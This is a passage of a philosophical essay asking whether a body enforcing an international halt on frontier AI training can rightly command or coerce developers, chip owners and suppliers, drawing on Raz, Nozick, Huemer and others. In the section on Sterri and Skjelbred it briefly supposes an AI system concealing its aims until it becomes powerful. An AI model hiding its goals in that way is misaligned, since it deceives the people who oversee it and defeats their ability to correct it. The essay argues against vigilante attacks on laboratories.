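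Raz was more cautious about orders that are within an authority's competence but clearly wrong. In the same book he considers whether such orders are binding but gives no opinion. He points out that a clear mistake need not be a large one. If somebody adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anybody can see that the total is wrong, though it may be off by very little. Another total might be off by thousands, and nobody would notice without redoing the sum. Authorities would remain useful if people could disregard clear mistakes, because spotting them does not require redoing the authority's work. If a misprint set the limit at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, which a phone can pass within minutes, developers would not need to study the science to know it was a mistake.

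The laboratory head who finds, two years into the halt, that the limit is much too strict cannot use this exception. The mistake may be large, but it took two years of research to discover. Raz's example of an arbitrator, elsewhere in the book, helps her more. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator must accept his decision even if they think it wrong, but they may disregard it if he had taken a bribe or was drunk while considering the case, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turns up. Her evidence is new, and the halting body could not have weighed it when it chose the limit.

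Researchers produce new results every week, so the halt would not last long if every new result released a developer from it. Unlike an arbitrator, a halting body continues to exist after its decision and can decide again. It therefore seems reasonable for a developer with new evidence to submit it and keep to the limit while the body examines it. But if the body refuses to examine the evidence, or takes years to do so, it is no longer weighing the reasons on her behalf, which was its only claim to her obedience. The draft treaty gives laboratories no right to an answer, so a body that followed the draft could lose its authority over the developers who had learned the most.

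### Whom a disobedient developer wrongs

Darwall's criticism would apply even to a halting body that met all of Raz's conditions. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) argues that the normal justification thesis supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. He imagines a financial expert whose instructions a saver would do best to treat as binding. Darwall thinks the saver might be foolish to ignore the expert, but that the expert has no authority over her. He says the same about an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner may be wise to treat the recording as an order, but the clock cannot hold her to account if she goes back to sleep. Darwall thinks that hiring a person to give the order would make no difference.

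On Darwall's own account, having authority over someone means being in a position to make demands of her and hold her responsible if she ignores them. If a man is standing on someone's foot, she can demand that he move. Bystanders can too, because they belong to a moral community whose members hold one another to such rules. Darwall denies that anyone can acquire this position just by being wise or useful. He takes the idea of a wrong kind of reason from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. Even if blaming a man would do a great deal of good, that does not show that he deserves the blame. Similarly, the good that would come of obeying an expert does not show that the expert is entitled to obedience.

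Raz had already considered a similar case in *The Morality of Freedom*, about a man at a cooking class who stops following the teacher's instructions. People hesitate to say that the teacher may demand obedience, and Raz thought this was because making one's own choices is part of living well. In reply, Darwall changed the case so that the man wants only to cook as well as possible, and still found that the teacher has no authority to demand compliance.

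Star and Delmas take Raz's side. They suggest that people doubt the teacher's authority because hardly anybody knows what is best for another adult, and that the doubt would fade if the teacher knew this perfectly and the student had good reason to believe she did. They add that someone who shouts to a stranger that the ice is giving way makes an authoritative demand, but they mean only that the stranger ought to heed it. They leave open whether anyone may blame him if he doesn't. This defence is not enough to support a halt, because the officials who order a laboratory to stop intend to hold its staff responsible if they carry on. The shouted warning is also hard to distinguish from good advice.

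Raz replied in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality* (2010) that he and Darwall were explaining different things. As Star and Delmas report it, he took Darwall to be describing when people may demand that others perform their existing duties or pay compensation for neglecting them. Raz wanted to explain the power to give people *new* duties, which governments claim over their subjects and parents over their children, and he denied that this power includes a right to hold anyone accountable. McBride, in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, finds that Raz's answer to the counterexample also seems to depend on two principles about knowledge. Such principles can explain why people are not bound by experts they have no good grounds to trust, but not why a trusted expert should be entitled to complain when people ignore him.

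Raz still described authority as a right to rule, but without standing to hold people accountable, that right seems weaker than the one Wolff and Simmons have in mind. If they are right about what governments claim, even a body that imposed a halt and fully met Raz's conditions would lack something it claimed to have.

Darwall's examples nevertheless differ from a halt because the saver and the sleeper risk only their own interests. According to Star and Delmas, Darwall thinks that Raz's test works only where the relevant reasons already make people answerable to one another. The laboratory head's reason not to kill strangers is of that kind, because the strangers can demand that she not endanger them. So Darwall has less reason to object to a halt than to the alarm clock. But on his account she answers to the people at risk, and the halting body could call her to account only as their representative.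 Any bystander may demand that she not kill people, whereas a body that demanded she keep to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on behalf of those at risk would also have to show that it represents them.

If she disobeys and the run is dangerous, she wrongs the people she endangers. If the run is harmless but other laboratories have held back, relying on the common limit, she wrongs them by taking advantage of their restraint. If it is harmless and disadvantages nobody, Raz can still say that she has broken a duty, as long as the order bound her, but it is hard to name anyone she has wronged. The normal justification thesis does not show that she wrongs the halting body itself in any of these cases.

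This affects what officials may do after a violation. A lender can forgive a debt because the borrower owes it to her. If the laboratory head owed obedience to the halting body, that body could perhaps forgive a secret training run in return for a fine. But if she endangered the public, paying the officials does not make amends to the people she put in danger, and the officials have no right to forgive her on their own behalf.

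### Consent, belonging and the standing to command

Raz's 2006 account of promises illustrates the secondary role he gave consent. He thought promises and orders create duties for the same kind of reason, because it is good, whatever anyone wants, for such acts to be binding in certain circumstances. On his account, a promise binds only if the person can understand what she is doing and foresee its likely consequences, being able to make promises of that sort gives people more control over their lives, and what she promises is not gravely immoral. A promise to become somebody's slave, for example, does not bind.

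A laboratory that signs a common limit in return for its rivals' signatures easily satisfies these requirements. By signing, it gains control over its competitors' conduct, which it could not control alone. It would have a duty to keep its word even if the body running the scheme judged no better than the laboratory did. A laboratory that promised to follow whatever orders a council might ever give would give up control, and it is much more doubtful that its promise would be binding.

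Belonging to a community can also create duties. In *The Morality of Freedom* Raz compares respect for the law with friendship. People who identify with their community and express this by respecting its laws have an obligation to obey that other citizens may lack, though nobody is obliged to adopt this attitude. A patriotic developer might be bound in this way by a limit her own parliament had passed, but few people are likely to identify with a technical committee in another country. Consent theorists can therefore agree with Raz that signing or belonging adds to what a developer owes. They disagree with him about the developer who has done neither, since he thinks she may still be bound.

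The philosopher N. P. Adams accepts much of Raz's theory but thinks that it looks at only one side of the relationship between an authority and its subjects. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams points out that it is often rational to defer to somebody who has no standing to *demand* deference. When a stranger tells a smoker to stop smoking, for example, she will commonly ask who he thinks he is. The stranger is right that smoking is bad for her, but he has treated her as his inferior, as though she either lacked common knowledge or were not entitled to decide for herself. People can therefore agree about what reasons somebody has and still disagree about who gets to decide how she responds to them.

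Adams therefore argues that it is appropriate for one person to command and another to defer only when four conditions all hold: duty, precedence, acceptance and trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is needed because people who defer make themselves vulnerable. A soldier who obeys an order to fight may die, while an employee who obeys an order to attend a meeting risks very little. A laboratory that stops training could lose its position if the halting body lets a favoured competitor continue. An owner who registers her chips gives their exact locations to a body that may, under Article XII of the draft treaty, authorise a member state to seize or destroy them. Raz's main test is whether she would follow her reasons better by reporting. Adams would also ask whether the body is fit to hold that kind of power over her.

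It is less clear that standing matters when other people's lives are in danger. If the smoker were at a petrol pump and a stranger shouted at her to put out her cigarette, few people would think she could reasonably take offence. Adams could answer that she should put it out because of the petrol, and that the stranger still has no authority over her. But if he then demanded a list of her matches every 90 days, she could reasonably be offended. Running a permanent system of reports and inspections therefore seems to require a good deal of standing, even though prohibiting something plainly dangerous requires little.

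Adams's proposal supports Simmons's view that good judgement alone does not put one person in charge of another, but it does not imply that only consent can. Adams also denies that people owe deference *to* the authority, so even if a halting body has full standing to command, it might not be the one a disobedient developer wrongs.

### What is left of the four orders

Within these limits, Raz's case for the order to stop a training run remains strong. The order binds the laboratory head if she can find out that the halting body judges such risks better than she does, or that it is getting her rivals to stop. It does not bind her if she is the better judge and everyone else is still training. Even then, the danger of the run may require her to stop, as Wolff and Simmons would agree.

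Raz can defend inspections and reports more easily than a consent theorist can. A common register can reassure competitors who have no way to check a laboratory head's expertise, even though she may be the world's leading expert on her own model. Raz compared such cases with taxes. People have a reason to pay an exact sum towards public services only once the law sets it. Likewise, the owner of 20 processors has a reason to report them once the limit is 16, even though the halt would survive without her report. But this reasoning covers only information that helps people trust one another's restraint. Tracking the jobs of former researchers would be much harder to justify in this way, because the independence condition counts against it.

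The chip supplier knows the least about the dangers, so he usually gains the most by following the list of forbidden buyers. If he has already promised chips to a laboratory on the list, his obligation depends, on Raz's view, on whether the halting body was supposed to consider existing contracts when it drew up the list. If it was, the order replaces his reason to deliver. If not, he has to weigh his promise against the order. A supplier who knows from inspecting a buyer's work that it is harmless is in the same position as the pharmacologist, unless letting suppliers make exceptions would make the list ineffective.

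Raz's concessions most weaken the demand that the laboratory head keep complying with a limit she thinks mistaken. Ordinary disagreement does not release her, however confident she feels. But she may disregard an order outside the body's competence, and she has a good case for disregarding the limit if the body will not examine important new evidence. She also has to notice if the body stops providing the service that justifies its authority. If her rivals quietly resume training and the body does nothing, or if its officials begin setting limits to please one government, the grounds for its authority over her are gone, even if the order has not changed.

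## Stopping dangerous work without a right to be obeyed

A body with no authority over the laboratory head might still be entitled to switch off her machines. David Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority?* retells an example from Raz that illustrates the difference. A man's neighbours keep filling his garden with smoke from their bonfire. He has no authority to order them to stop, but he may well have a right to *make* them stop, perhaps by threatening to light bonfires of his own. If a halt can rest on a right of this kind, its defenders can concede everything Wolff and Simmons say about obedience. The halting body would have only a liberty to coerce, and its orders would not give the laboratory head any new duty.

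### A right that anyone may enforce

The idea goes back to Locke, who thought that people without a government would still live under a moral law against harming one another. He thought this law would be useless if nobody could enforce it, and concluded that everyone had the right to do so. According to LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a textbook chapter on Nozick, victims in Locke's state of nature may exact compensation, and punishment may be only as severe as is needed to prevent further offences. On this view, officials need no special standing, because a government that stops a criminal is using a right its citizens already had.

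A halt would stop people before they had harmed anyone, including some who never would have. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considers whether this kind of prevention can be justified. He imagines a few independent people living among the clients of a private protection agency. The independents punish anyone they think has wronged them, so they may punish an innocent client. The agency could wait and penalise their mistakes afterwards, but by then the client might be dead. Nozick thinks that if an independent is likely enough to be mistaken, the agency is justified in stopping him until it has found out whether he is in the right.

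People who stop a dangerous activity often owe no compensation. Nozick's examples are a woman who stops a man from playing Russian roulette on her, and residents who prevent a nearby factory from using a very risky but efficient process. The residents need not make up the owner's lost profits, even though the process would be harmless if all went well. If the warnings about AI are sound, a frontier training run resembles the factory's process.

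Nozick thinks some people who are forbidden to take risks should be compensated. An epileptic who may not drive is seriously disadvantaged in a society that depends on cars, though he might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. Those who are safer because of the ban must make up for that disadvantage. Nozick measures it against other people's normal situation, not against what the person could have earned. A laboratory that could still sell smaller models would therefore get nothing, but a researcher whose only trade the halt abolished might have a claim. A laboratory also could not demand whatever price it liked for stopping, because Nozick thinks that people who pay someone not to endanger them end up no better off than if he had left them alone.

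Nozick wanted these principles to show how a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step. The case for a halt needs only the narrower claim that people may stop others from putting them at risk of death, but it faces the same problem about risk that Nozick admitted he could not solve.

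### How much risk justifies stopping someone

Most believers in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Nozick considers extending this view to risks by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and counting an act as a violation when the result reaches some threshold. A threshold of one penny would forbid almost everything. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it is a penny's worth of expected harm, so driving to the shops would be forbidden. A higher threshold would seem arbitrary, and Nozick found no principled way to choose one.

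A one-in-ten chance that a training run kills everyone is above any sensible limit on the risk one person may impose on another. The case is less clear if the chance is one in 100,000. Each person would then face the same risk as from one shot of a gun with 100,000 chambers, an example from Nozick. The expected number of deaths would be about 80,000, but a test based on each person's own risk leaves out that total. A defender of the halt may reasonably think the number of people in danger should count, but that doesn't follow from each person's right not to be endangered.

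A further difficulty is that many small risks can add up. Suppose people may be expected to tolerate a yearly risk of one in 10,000, and 50 laboratories each add one in 250,000. Together they impose a risk of one in 5,000, twice the tolerable amount, although each laboratory's share is far below the limit. Stopping any 25 of them would bring the total down to the limit. Nozick says that people in danger may band together against the whole set of activities, but that banning every one would be stricter than necessary. He also argues that nobody is entitled to choose which ones may continue, because a group has only the rights its members had separately, and no member had the right to make that choice. The laboratories could allocate permits by lottery, but each would do better if the others joined the scheme while it stayed out.

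The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would involve this kind of choice, since officials would approve some medium-sized runs and refuse others. A flat ban on runs that are dangerous in themselves is therefore easier to justify without appealing to authority than a licensing scheme, even though licensing would leave developers freer.

### Forcing people who endanger nobody

The man playing roulette is himself the threat, but much of the burden of a halt would fall on people who threaten no one. To justify coercing them, a defender of the halt needs an argument from rescue. The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer, who denies that any state has authority, gives one in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority* (2025). A lifeboat is taking on water and too few passengers are willing to bail. If persuasion fails, Huemer says, a passenger with a gun may force the others to bail. Anyone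 else on board would have been equally entitled to do so, and saving the boat doesn't make the gunman its captain. He may use only as much coercion as he needs to keep the boat afloat, and he may not tell people what to eat or take money from some to give to others.

Huemer's 2013 book sets even stricter conditions, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib. The gunman may use force only if his plan is correct or at least well justified, and its expected benefits are very large and much larger than its expected harms. He acts wrongly if he makes the passengers scoop water into the boat or pray to Poseidon, or if he also collects $50 for his friend Sally. The passengers have to bail because the boat is sinking, and the gunman's order gives them no further reason to.

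Wellman, in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, applies similar reasoning to states. He argues that a state may coerce people because of the danger that others are in, just as somebody may take a stranger's car without permission to drive a woman to hospital if she will otherwise die. He doubts that a state can justify coercing people by the benefits they receive, since a rugged individualist might prefer to take her chances without a state. Klosko, in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, describes another of Wellman's cases, in which three women each own part of a bus that a group of people needs to escape from danger. A mechanic may take the parts and assemble the bus, and a state may force the women to hand them over, provided the rescue does not burden the women unreasonably.

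The lifeboat analogy is a good answer to a developer who says she would accept the risks of superintelligence for its benefits. She may risk her own life, but the danger to other people justifies stopping her. The analogy is weaker in other respects. Bailing takes an afternoon, whereas the halt might last for decades. Everyone in the lifeboat can see the water, but AI researchers disagree about whether the danger exists.

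Rescue arguments are also hard to limit. One reader of Huemer's essay objected that if people may threaten others to save a boat, they might also force a doctor to perform surgery they cannot afford. Huemer concedes that nobody has a precise account of how large a harm must be to justify violating someone's rights. A body that justified a halt only as a rescue could always claim that its next intrusion was part of the emergency.

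### People who never agreed to the risk

Consent theorists object that a halt would bind developers who never agreed to it. But the people whom AI might kill never agreed to that risk either, so consent can also be used to defend a halt. The argument is that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent. Developers who try to build superintelligence expose everyone to such a risk, and hardly anybody has consented. So the developers act wrongly, and others may stop them.

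The two appeals to consent are compatible, because the right Simmons defends protects people only from duties created by orders. A developer can therefore use consent theory to reject a demand for obedience, but not to answer people who are only defending themselves.

The best reply on her behalf is that ordinary life is full of risks nobody consented to. Drivers endanger pedestrians, mines and railways endanger passers-by, and a rule against every such risk would bring normal life to a stop. According to Nozick, the legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would be willing to pool *normal* risks of death. Each person may impose these risks on others for her own ends, and in return she accepts the same from them. Nozick noticed that the bargain is imperfect, since a child who dies in a road accident never gets to impose such risks for her own ends.

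Frontier AI fits Fried's risk pool badly. A pedestrian endangered by drivers may drive home that evening, but only a handful of companies can impose a risk of extinction, and the people they endanger get no comparable freedom in return. Developers might answer that everyone will share in the medicines and wealth that AI produces. That may be true, but Nozick argues that nobody can "just act so as to give people benefits" and then demand payment. Imposing danger on them in return for the benefits seems no better. Fried's claim also concerns what people *would* agree to, and Simmons rejects hypothetical agreement as a substitute for actual agreement. A consent theorist who defends developers by appealing to the risk pool has therefore abandoned the requirement of actual consent that they apply to the halting body.

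Developers can also deny that the risk is real. If they are right, they are not endangering anyone, and the question of consent never arises. The argument mostly depends on whether the risk is real, but does not settle it. Still, a man who points a gun at someone and sincerely insists that it is empty cannot expect her to take his word for it. She may take it from him and look if she has good grounds to think it may be loaded, but not if he is holding a telephone and her only ground is that guns frighten her. The reversed argument is therefore strong against a laboratory that cannot answer serious evidence of danger, and weak against one whose work merely alarms people.

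### The limits on force

Huemer's rules for the gunman include most of the usual limits on defensive force. One is that force must be *necessary*. It is wrong to threaten the laboratory head if she would stop after seeing the evidence, and wrong to arrest her staff if cutting the power would end the run. Force that achieves nothing is also unnecessary, and closing one laboratory while ten others continue may leave everybody in the same danger.

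Force must also be *proportionate*, meaning that the harm it does must not be too great for the harm it prevents. Losing a training run costs money, but that loss is small compared with the benefit of even a modest reduction in a risk to everyone. Destroying a foreign data centre could kill people and start a war, possibly between nuclear powers. The harm to patients who might wait longer for new treatments because of the halt should also be counted.

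A person harmed by the use of force should normally be *liable* to that harm. On a broad view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense*, a person is liable to a harm if she has a duty to bear it. Philosophers dispute how much this depends on her beliefs, intentions and blameworthiness, and how much on whether she is causing the threat. The laboratory head honestly thinks her run is safe, so she may be blameless even if it endangers people. Her blamelessness hardly matters if she loses only the run, but it matters a great deal if the force might injure her. A cleaner or night guard in the same building has done nothing to make him a fair target.

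Finally, those who use force need good *evidence*. Neither the developer's confidence nor other people's fear is enough.

These limits rule out private attacks on laboratories and their staff. Bombing a data centre or assaulting a researcher would fail the test of necessity, because it would not stop the other laboratories. It would also endanger people who are not liable to any harm. The attacker would know less about the systems than a government that can demand test results, and nobody would have checked his reasoning. He could not claim that violence was the only remedy where legislatures, courts and regulators can act.

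Nozick's theory gives a further reason against a vigilante who attacks researchers based on his own forecasts. Nozick says that anyone may stop a man who decides whom to punish by consulting tea leaves, because he endangers everyone he might mistake for an offender. The vigilante is dangerous in the same way, so the principle that lets officials shut down a reckless laboratory also lets them arrest him.

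Locke thought that people are partial when they judge their own cases, and he saw government as the remedy. Public institutions can hear the developer's side, apply one test to every laboratory, publish their evidence and correct their mistakes. They can also stop all the laboratories at once, which no private person can do. These are reasons to leave force to public bodies, which are likely to use it better, whether or not officials have a special right to be obeyed. The same reasons count against the use of force by some governments. A powerful state that bombed a rival's data centre while its own companies went on training would be judging its own case, and it could hardly claim that the bombing was necessary when it had not yet stopped those companies.

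Defending others also justifies intervention only while the danger lasts. If the laboratory head has finished her run and it was harmless, fining her protects nobody from it. Officials might still argue that the fine deters others, but they would then be penalising her to influence other people's conduct, which is much harder to justify than stopping a dangerous run.

### Whether force respects liberty better than commands

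Owens argues that command and coercion pose the same problem for autonomy. This challenges defenders of the halt who might hope that force offends less against autonomy than authority does, since officials who cut the power don't ask the laboratory head to surrender her judgement. Owens thinks that to act freely is to be answerable for what one does. When an officer gives a soldier a binding order to confiscate a car, the officer takes over responsibility for the confiscation, and the soldier can send the angry owner to the officer. Threats have a similar effect, though they work differently. If a gunman forces a bank clerk to injure a colleague, the clerk has an excuse and the gunman must answer for the injury. Owens suggests that a command is an easier and more sophisticated way to get the effect of a threat.

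If he is right, a laboratory head who shuts down for fear of prison loses the same liberty as one who obeys a binding order. Wolff should object to both, since he too connects autonomy with responsibility. Force can also injure people, and threats can terrify them. Owens points out that a pacifist might accept commands and still reject coercion.

Owens's argument also counts against the anarchist. Owens holds that if people are justified in taking someone's liberty by command or by coercion, an important objection to taking it in the other way disappears. He uses this to explain why those who may command may often coerce as well, but the reasoning also applies in reverse. An anarchist who agrees that the halting body may *force* the laboratory head to stop can no longer object, on grounds of liberty alone, to its ordering her to stop. He can still argue, as Simmons does, that nothing gives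 the body the power to create duties, but Wolff's objection is much weaker.

The loss of liberty also varies in seriousness. Owens thinks that laws in general limit people's liberty because the state stands ready to compel obedience, but that this is much easier to justify for the law against murder than for many other laws. A developer whose run really threatens strangers loses only an option she had no right to take, while the owner of a few harmless processors loses something that was hers. On Owens's account, a person gives up responsibility only if she acts *because* of the threat or command, so a laboratory head who stops because the evidence persuades her keeps her liberty. This gives a halting body a reason, besides the rule against unnecessary force, to explain itself before it threatens anyone.

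### Where authority becomes necessary

The order to stop a training run suits this approach best, because officials use force against the person who creates the danger. They could also stop a run while they found out whether it was dangerous, as Nozick's agency may do with an independent. Once they had established that it was safe, they would have to let it continue, unless it would draw other laboratories back into the race. A body with authority could hold the developer to the limit even if the run was safe and would not have that effect.

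The limit itself is harder to justify. Massimo Renzo, replying to Huemer in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority*, changes the lifeboat example so that the passengers can't swim and must row to land instead of bailing out a leak. If each person rows in the direction she thinks best, they will get nowhere. They have to agree on a direction, a technique and turns for resting, and sensible people will disagree about all three. Renzo concludes that they need somebody whose decisions bind them. Stopping an obviously dangerous run is like bailing, since one person can do it without waiting for a common plan. Choosing 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over some other number is more like choosing a course. Huemer could reply that a gunman would also be justified in forcing people to row, if any course will do and they will drown without one. That would justify enforcing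 the number, but it would not make it wrong for the laboratory head to exceed it unnoticed when her run endangers nobody.

Inspection raises the question of whether people threaten others merely by staying outside a protective scheme. Renzo (2011), in *State Legitimacy and Self-Defence*, argues that anarchists who refuse to enter the state expose their neighbours to the dangers of life without one, so the neighbours may defend themselves by making them join. Uwe Steinhoff replies that refusing to be subject to an authority is not a threat. He seems right about the owner of 20 processors who declines to register them. As on Simmons's view, officials would need good evidence against her to justify inspecting her machines as self-defence. Without it, they would have to justify the inspection as part of a rescue. Like the owners of the bus parts, she could be made to contribute something small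 that the scheme needs.

That might justify an inspection, but force is a poor way to keep a register. Inspectors can force their way only into sites they know about, and they would depend on owners to tell them about other machines. A body that has only a liberty to coerce gives those owners no duty to do so. Some would report because they feared penalties or saw the point of the register, but rival governments would have to guess how many machines stayed hidden. A halt first needs real authority when it requires owners to report every 90 days, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything.

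A chip supplier who knowingly equips a reckless laboratory is like someone who hands bullets to a man playing Russian roulette, and others may stop him on the same grounds. Most suppliers would not be doing this, yet the draft treaty's presumption against outside buyers would make many of them refuse harmless customers. Rescue is the only ground that could justify this requirement, and only while the costs were reasonable. On Nozick's principle, a small dealer who lost his whole livelihood might be owed compensation, but a large manufacturer who lost his most profitable buyers would not. Officials could stop a forbidden shipment at the port, but a supplier would do no wrong by trying to send it to a buyer who really was harmless.

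The lifeboat case gives the least support for requiring continued compliance with a mistaken limit. The gunman may force people to carry out a plan only while it is well justified. Likewise, if the limit is mistaken, officials may no longer use force to keep the laboratory head below it once they have had a fair chance to study her evidence against it, and she never had a duty to stay there.

Renzo, like Raz, thinks that authorities need more leeway than this. If the person in charge of the boat picks a route that is somewhat too long, or wrongly believes that the boat will go faster if people sit in a certain way, the others should still follow him, because they need an authority to reach land and no authority is infallible. Huemer answers that people don't allow large corporations a quota of wrongful acts just because some mistakes are inevitable, and that they shouldn't allow states one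 either. This disagreement would matter little during an afternoon in a lifeboat, but a halt that lasted for decades would certainly include mistakes, some of which would take years to find and correct. Under Huemer's rule, officials would wrong developers each time they enforced a mistaken limit without good grounds, and developers would do nothing wrong by evading it whenever they could do so safely.

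## Whether consent to a halt can be obtained, and whether refusing it counts

If developers may evade a mistaken limit whenever they can do so safely, a halt will hold only as long as they rarely think it is mistaken. A body that wants them to comply even when they think it is mistaken needs them to have a duty to obey. According to consent theorists, an uncontroversial way to create that duty is to get the developers to agree. Many developers signed a document in 2026, but it fell well short of a halt.

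### What developers have signed

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its co-founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A few days later, the software developer Willison put the number at 1,324. The signatories ask the American government to back an international project to build the technical means and institutions for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to the text reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They do not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

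The people who signed the letter agreed that someone should be able to slow AI development, but not that they would obey whoever did it. Similarly, a householder who asks her town to buy a fire engine has not agreed to leave her house whenever a firefighter tells her to. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous. Consent has to be given to someone who can rely on it, and if the laboratory head had signed anonymously, her competitors could not have held her to anything.

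Employees cannot commit their employers by signing, either. OpenAI and Anthropic did endorse the letter, as thezvi reported, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories acknowledge that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone, so many of them might accept a limit if their competitors accepted it too.

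A consent theorist could propose that the companies sign an agreement that takes effect only once all of them have signed, so that nobody risks stopping alone. But a single refusal would then prevent it from taking effect. If ten companies were each 90 percent likely to sign, and decided independently, all ten would sign only about 35 percent of the time. In practice companies watch one another, so a few early signatures might persuade the rest to sign, or a prominent refusal might deter them. The agreement would also have to cover companies that do not exist yet, because a laboratory founded five years into the halt would not have signed and could start training while the signatories kept their word.

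A company can also reverse its own decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work during 2026, and both remained free to resume. In February, Anthropic also revised its standing pledge to pause. It needed nobody's permission, whereas someone who makes a promise normally needs the other party's permission to change it. The pledge was therefore closer to a statement of policy, and other people relied on it at their own risk. The White House Accord of September 2026 has several signatories, but it is voluntary and gives nobody the power to order them to stop.

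Companies have also held back products without consenting to do so. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. This compliance is poor evidence of consent, since a company that saw the controls only as threats would probably have done the same.

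### What the public and governments can agree to

Polling by the Future of Life Institute found that 64 percent agreed with its call to prohibit superintelligence, while 5 percent supported the status quo. The institute was campaigning for the ban, which is a reason for some caution, but the gap is wide. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for laboratories to stop together when tests reveal dangers, cites a survey of 51 experts on a narrower question. Of these, 93 percent agreed that laboratories aiming to build human-level AI "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Agreeing to a pause on that condition does not show that they would support an immediate halt.

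Almost no one who answers a poll about halting AI development runs a laboratory, so most respondents who favor a halt are agreeing that other people should stop. Even a large majority cannot waive a laboratory head's rights for her. Polls better support the argument that developers impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. If 64 percent of people want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, developers can hardly claim that the public has accepted the danger.

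Governments can consent to a treaty. If the United States ratified the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, other members could complain if the country broke the limits, and it could not reasonably treat an agreed inspection as a violation of its sovereignty. But these claims hold only between states and add nothing to the government's authority over the laboratory head. She could not leave the treaty when she liked, although her government might withdraw without asking her.

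A treaty could still change what she owes to foreign laboratories, since she may wrong them if they stop in reliance on it and she carries on. But the signing alone would not create this duty.

Officials might do better to seek agreement from developers one at a time, for instance by selling advanced chips only to buyers who accept the limits. This would also reach new companies, since they need chips. A buyer who could get chips elsewhere and freely accepted the conditions would be obliged to keep to them. But the draft treaty would also forbid unauthorised sales. If the government first forcibly cuts off every other source, the buyer's signature looks less like consent and more like a requirement for staying in business. Consent theorists usually require that a person be able to refuse without extreme hardship. It is harder to say whether that condition protects someone who wants to buy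 the means to do something dangerous, since she may have no right to them on any terms.

### Building support for a ban through labour unrest

Enough public support could make a ban enforceable, whether or not developers agreed to it. Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents* (*Philosophy of AI*) proposes winning that support through labour movements. It responds to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argue that preventing small AI accidents may make a catastrophe more likely, because people will not support a ban until they have seen serious harm. On that argument, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban.

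Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may turn out to be unnecessary. They also think the plan is unreliable. If a system killed a few people, the companies that profit from it could call the deaths a fixable fault. A much worse accident might come too late for anyone to respond. A system that concealed its aims until it was powerful might cause no early accidents at all.

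Some politicians react to warnings, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would expect. In a letter dated 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws described recent behaviour by AI models as "a warning shot to us all". They asked the laboratories to work together on pacing development, which is much less than a lasting international ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on automation instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions, small businesses and employers' organisations might unite behind a ban on frontier research, which would also protect humanity from extinction. The change would have to be fast, because workers who lose their jobs gradually may blame themselves, and governments can calm them with small concessions. People who want a ban might therefore have to support faster automation for a time and oppose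 policies that soften its effects.

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious. Mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, make wars more likely and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. They still think the plan is better than exploiting accidents, partly because people generally regard automation as a permissible way to harm workers, since it benefits almost everyone in the long run. But that defence is weaker here than in ordinary business, because the plan is to make workers bear the harms of automation and then stop the technology before many of the benefits arrive.

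The plan also fits badly with consent. Sterri and Skjelbred say that campaigners who had done nothing to prevent automation would find it hard to organise workers against it. They imagine one group speeding up automation while another builds the coalition against it. They think the plan would undermine itself if the public found out, and leave open whether the two groups could coordinate in secret. If workers' support depends on concealing how their grievance arose, it is not well informed. Even if they knew everything, their support would not be the laboratory head's consent.

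### When it is wrong to refuse

Some developers would refuse any halt, and if the danger is real, some of those refusals would be wrong. Raz thought that perverse refusals should not release people from an authority, but he did not think consent very important. The political philosopher David Estlund starts from consent theory, and in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005) he argued that refusals, like agreements, can be void.

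Everyone accepts that consent is sometimes void, for example when a person gives it at gunpoint. Consent theorists set no such standards for refusal, which they think keeps a person free of authority whatever her motives. They could explain this by saying that the conditions on consent exist only to ensure that it expresses the person's own will, and a spiteful refusal does express her will. But then someone who sincerely wanted to become a slave could do so by consenting. Simmons and many others deny this because they think nobody can bind herself to an immoral arrangement. They therefore accept that an agreement can be void because it is wrong, and Estlund asks why a refusal cannot be void for the same reason.

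Estlund gives the example of a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash. She tells an unhurt passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. Joe would be wrong not to agree. If he refuses anyway, consent theory implies that he may still have duties to the injured, but that her instructions have no authority over him. Estlund finds it implausible that Joe could escape her authority by behaving despicably. He concludes that Joe's refusal is void, so Joe must obey her as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this idea *normative consent*.

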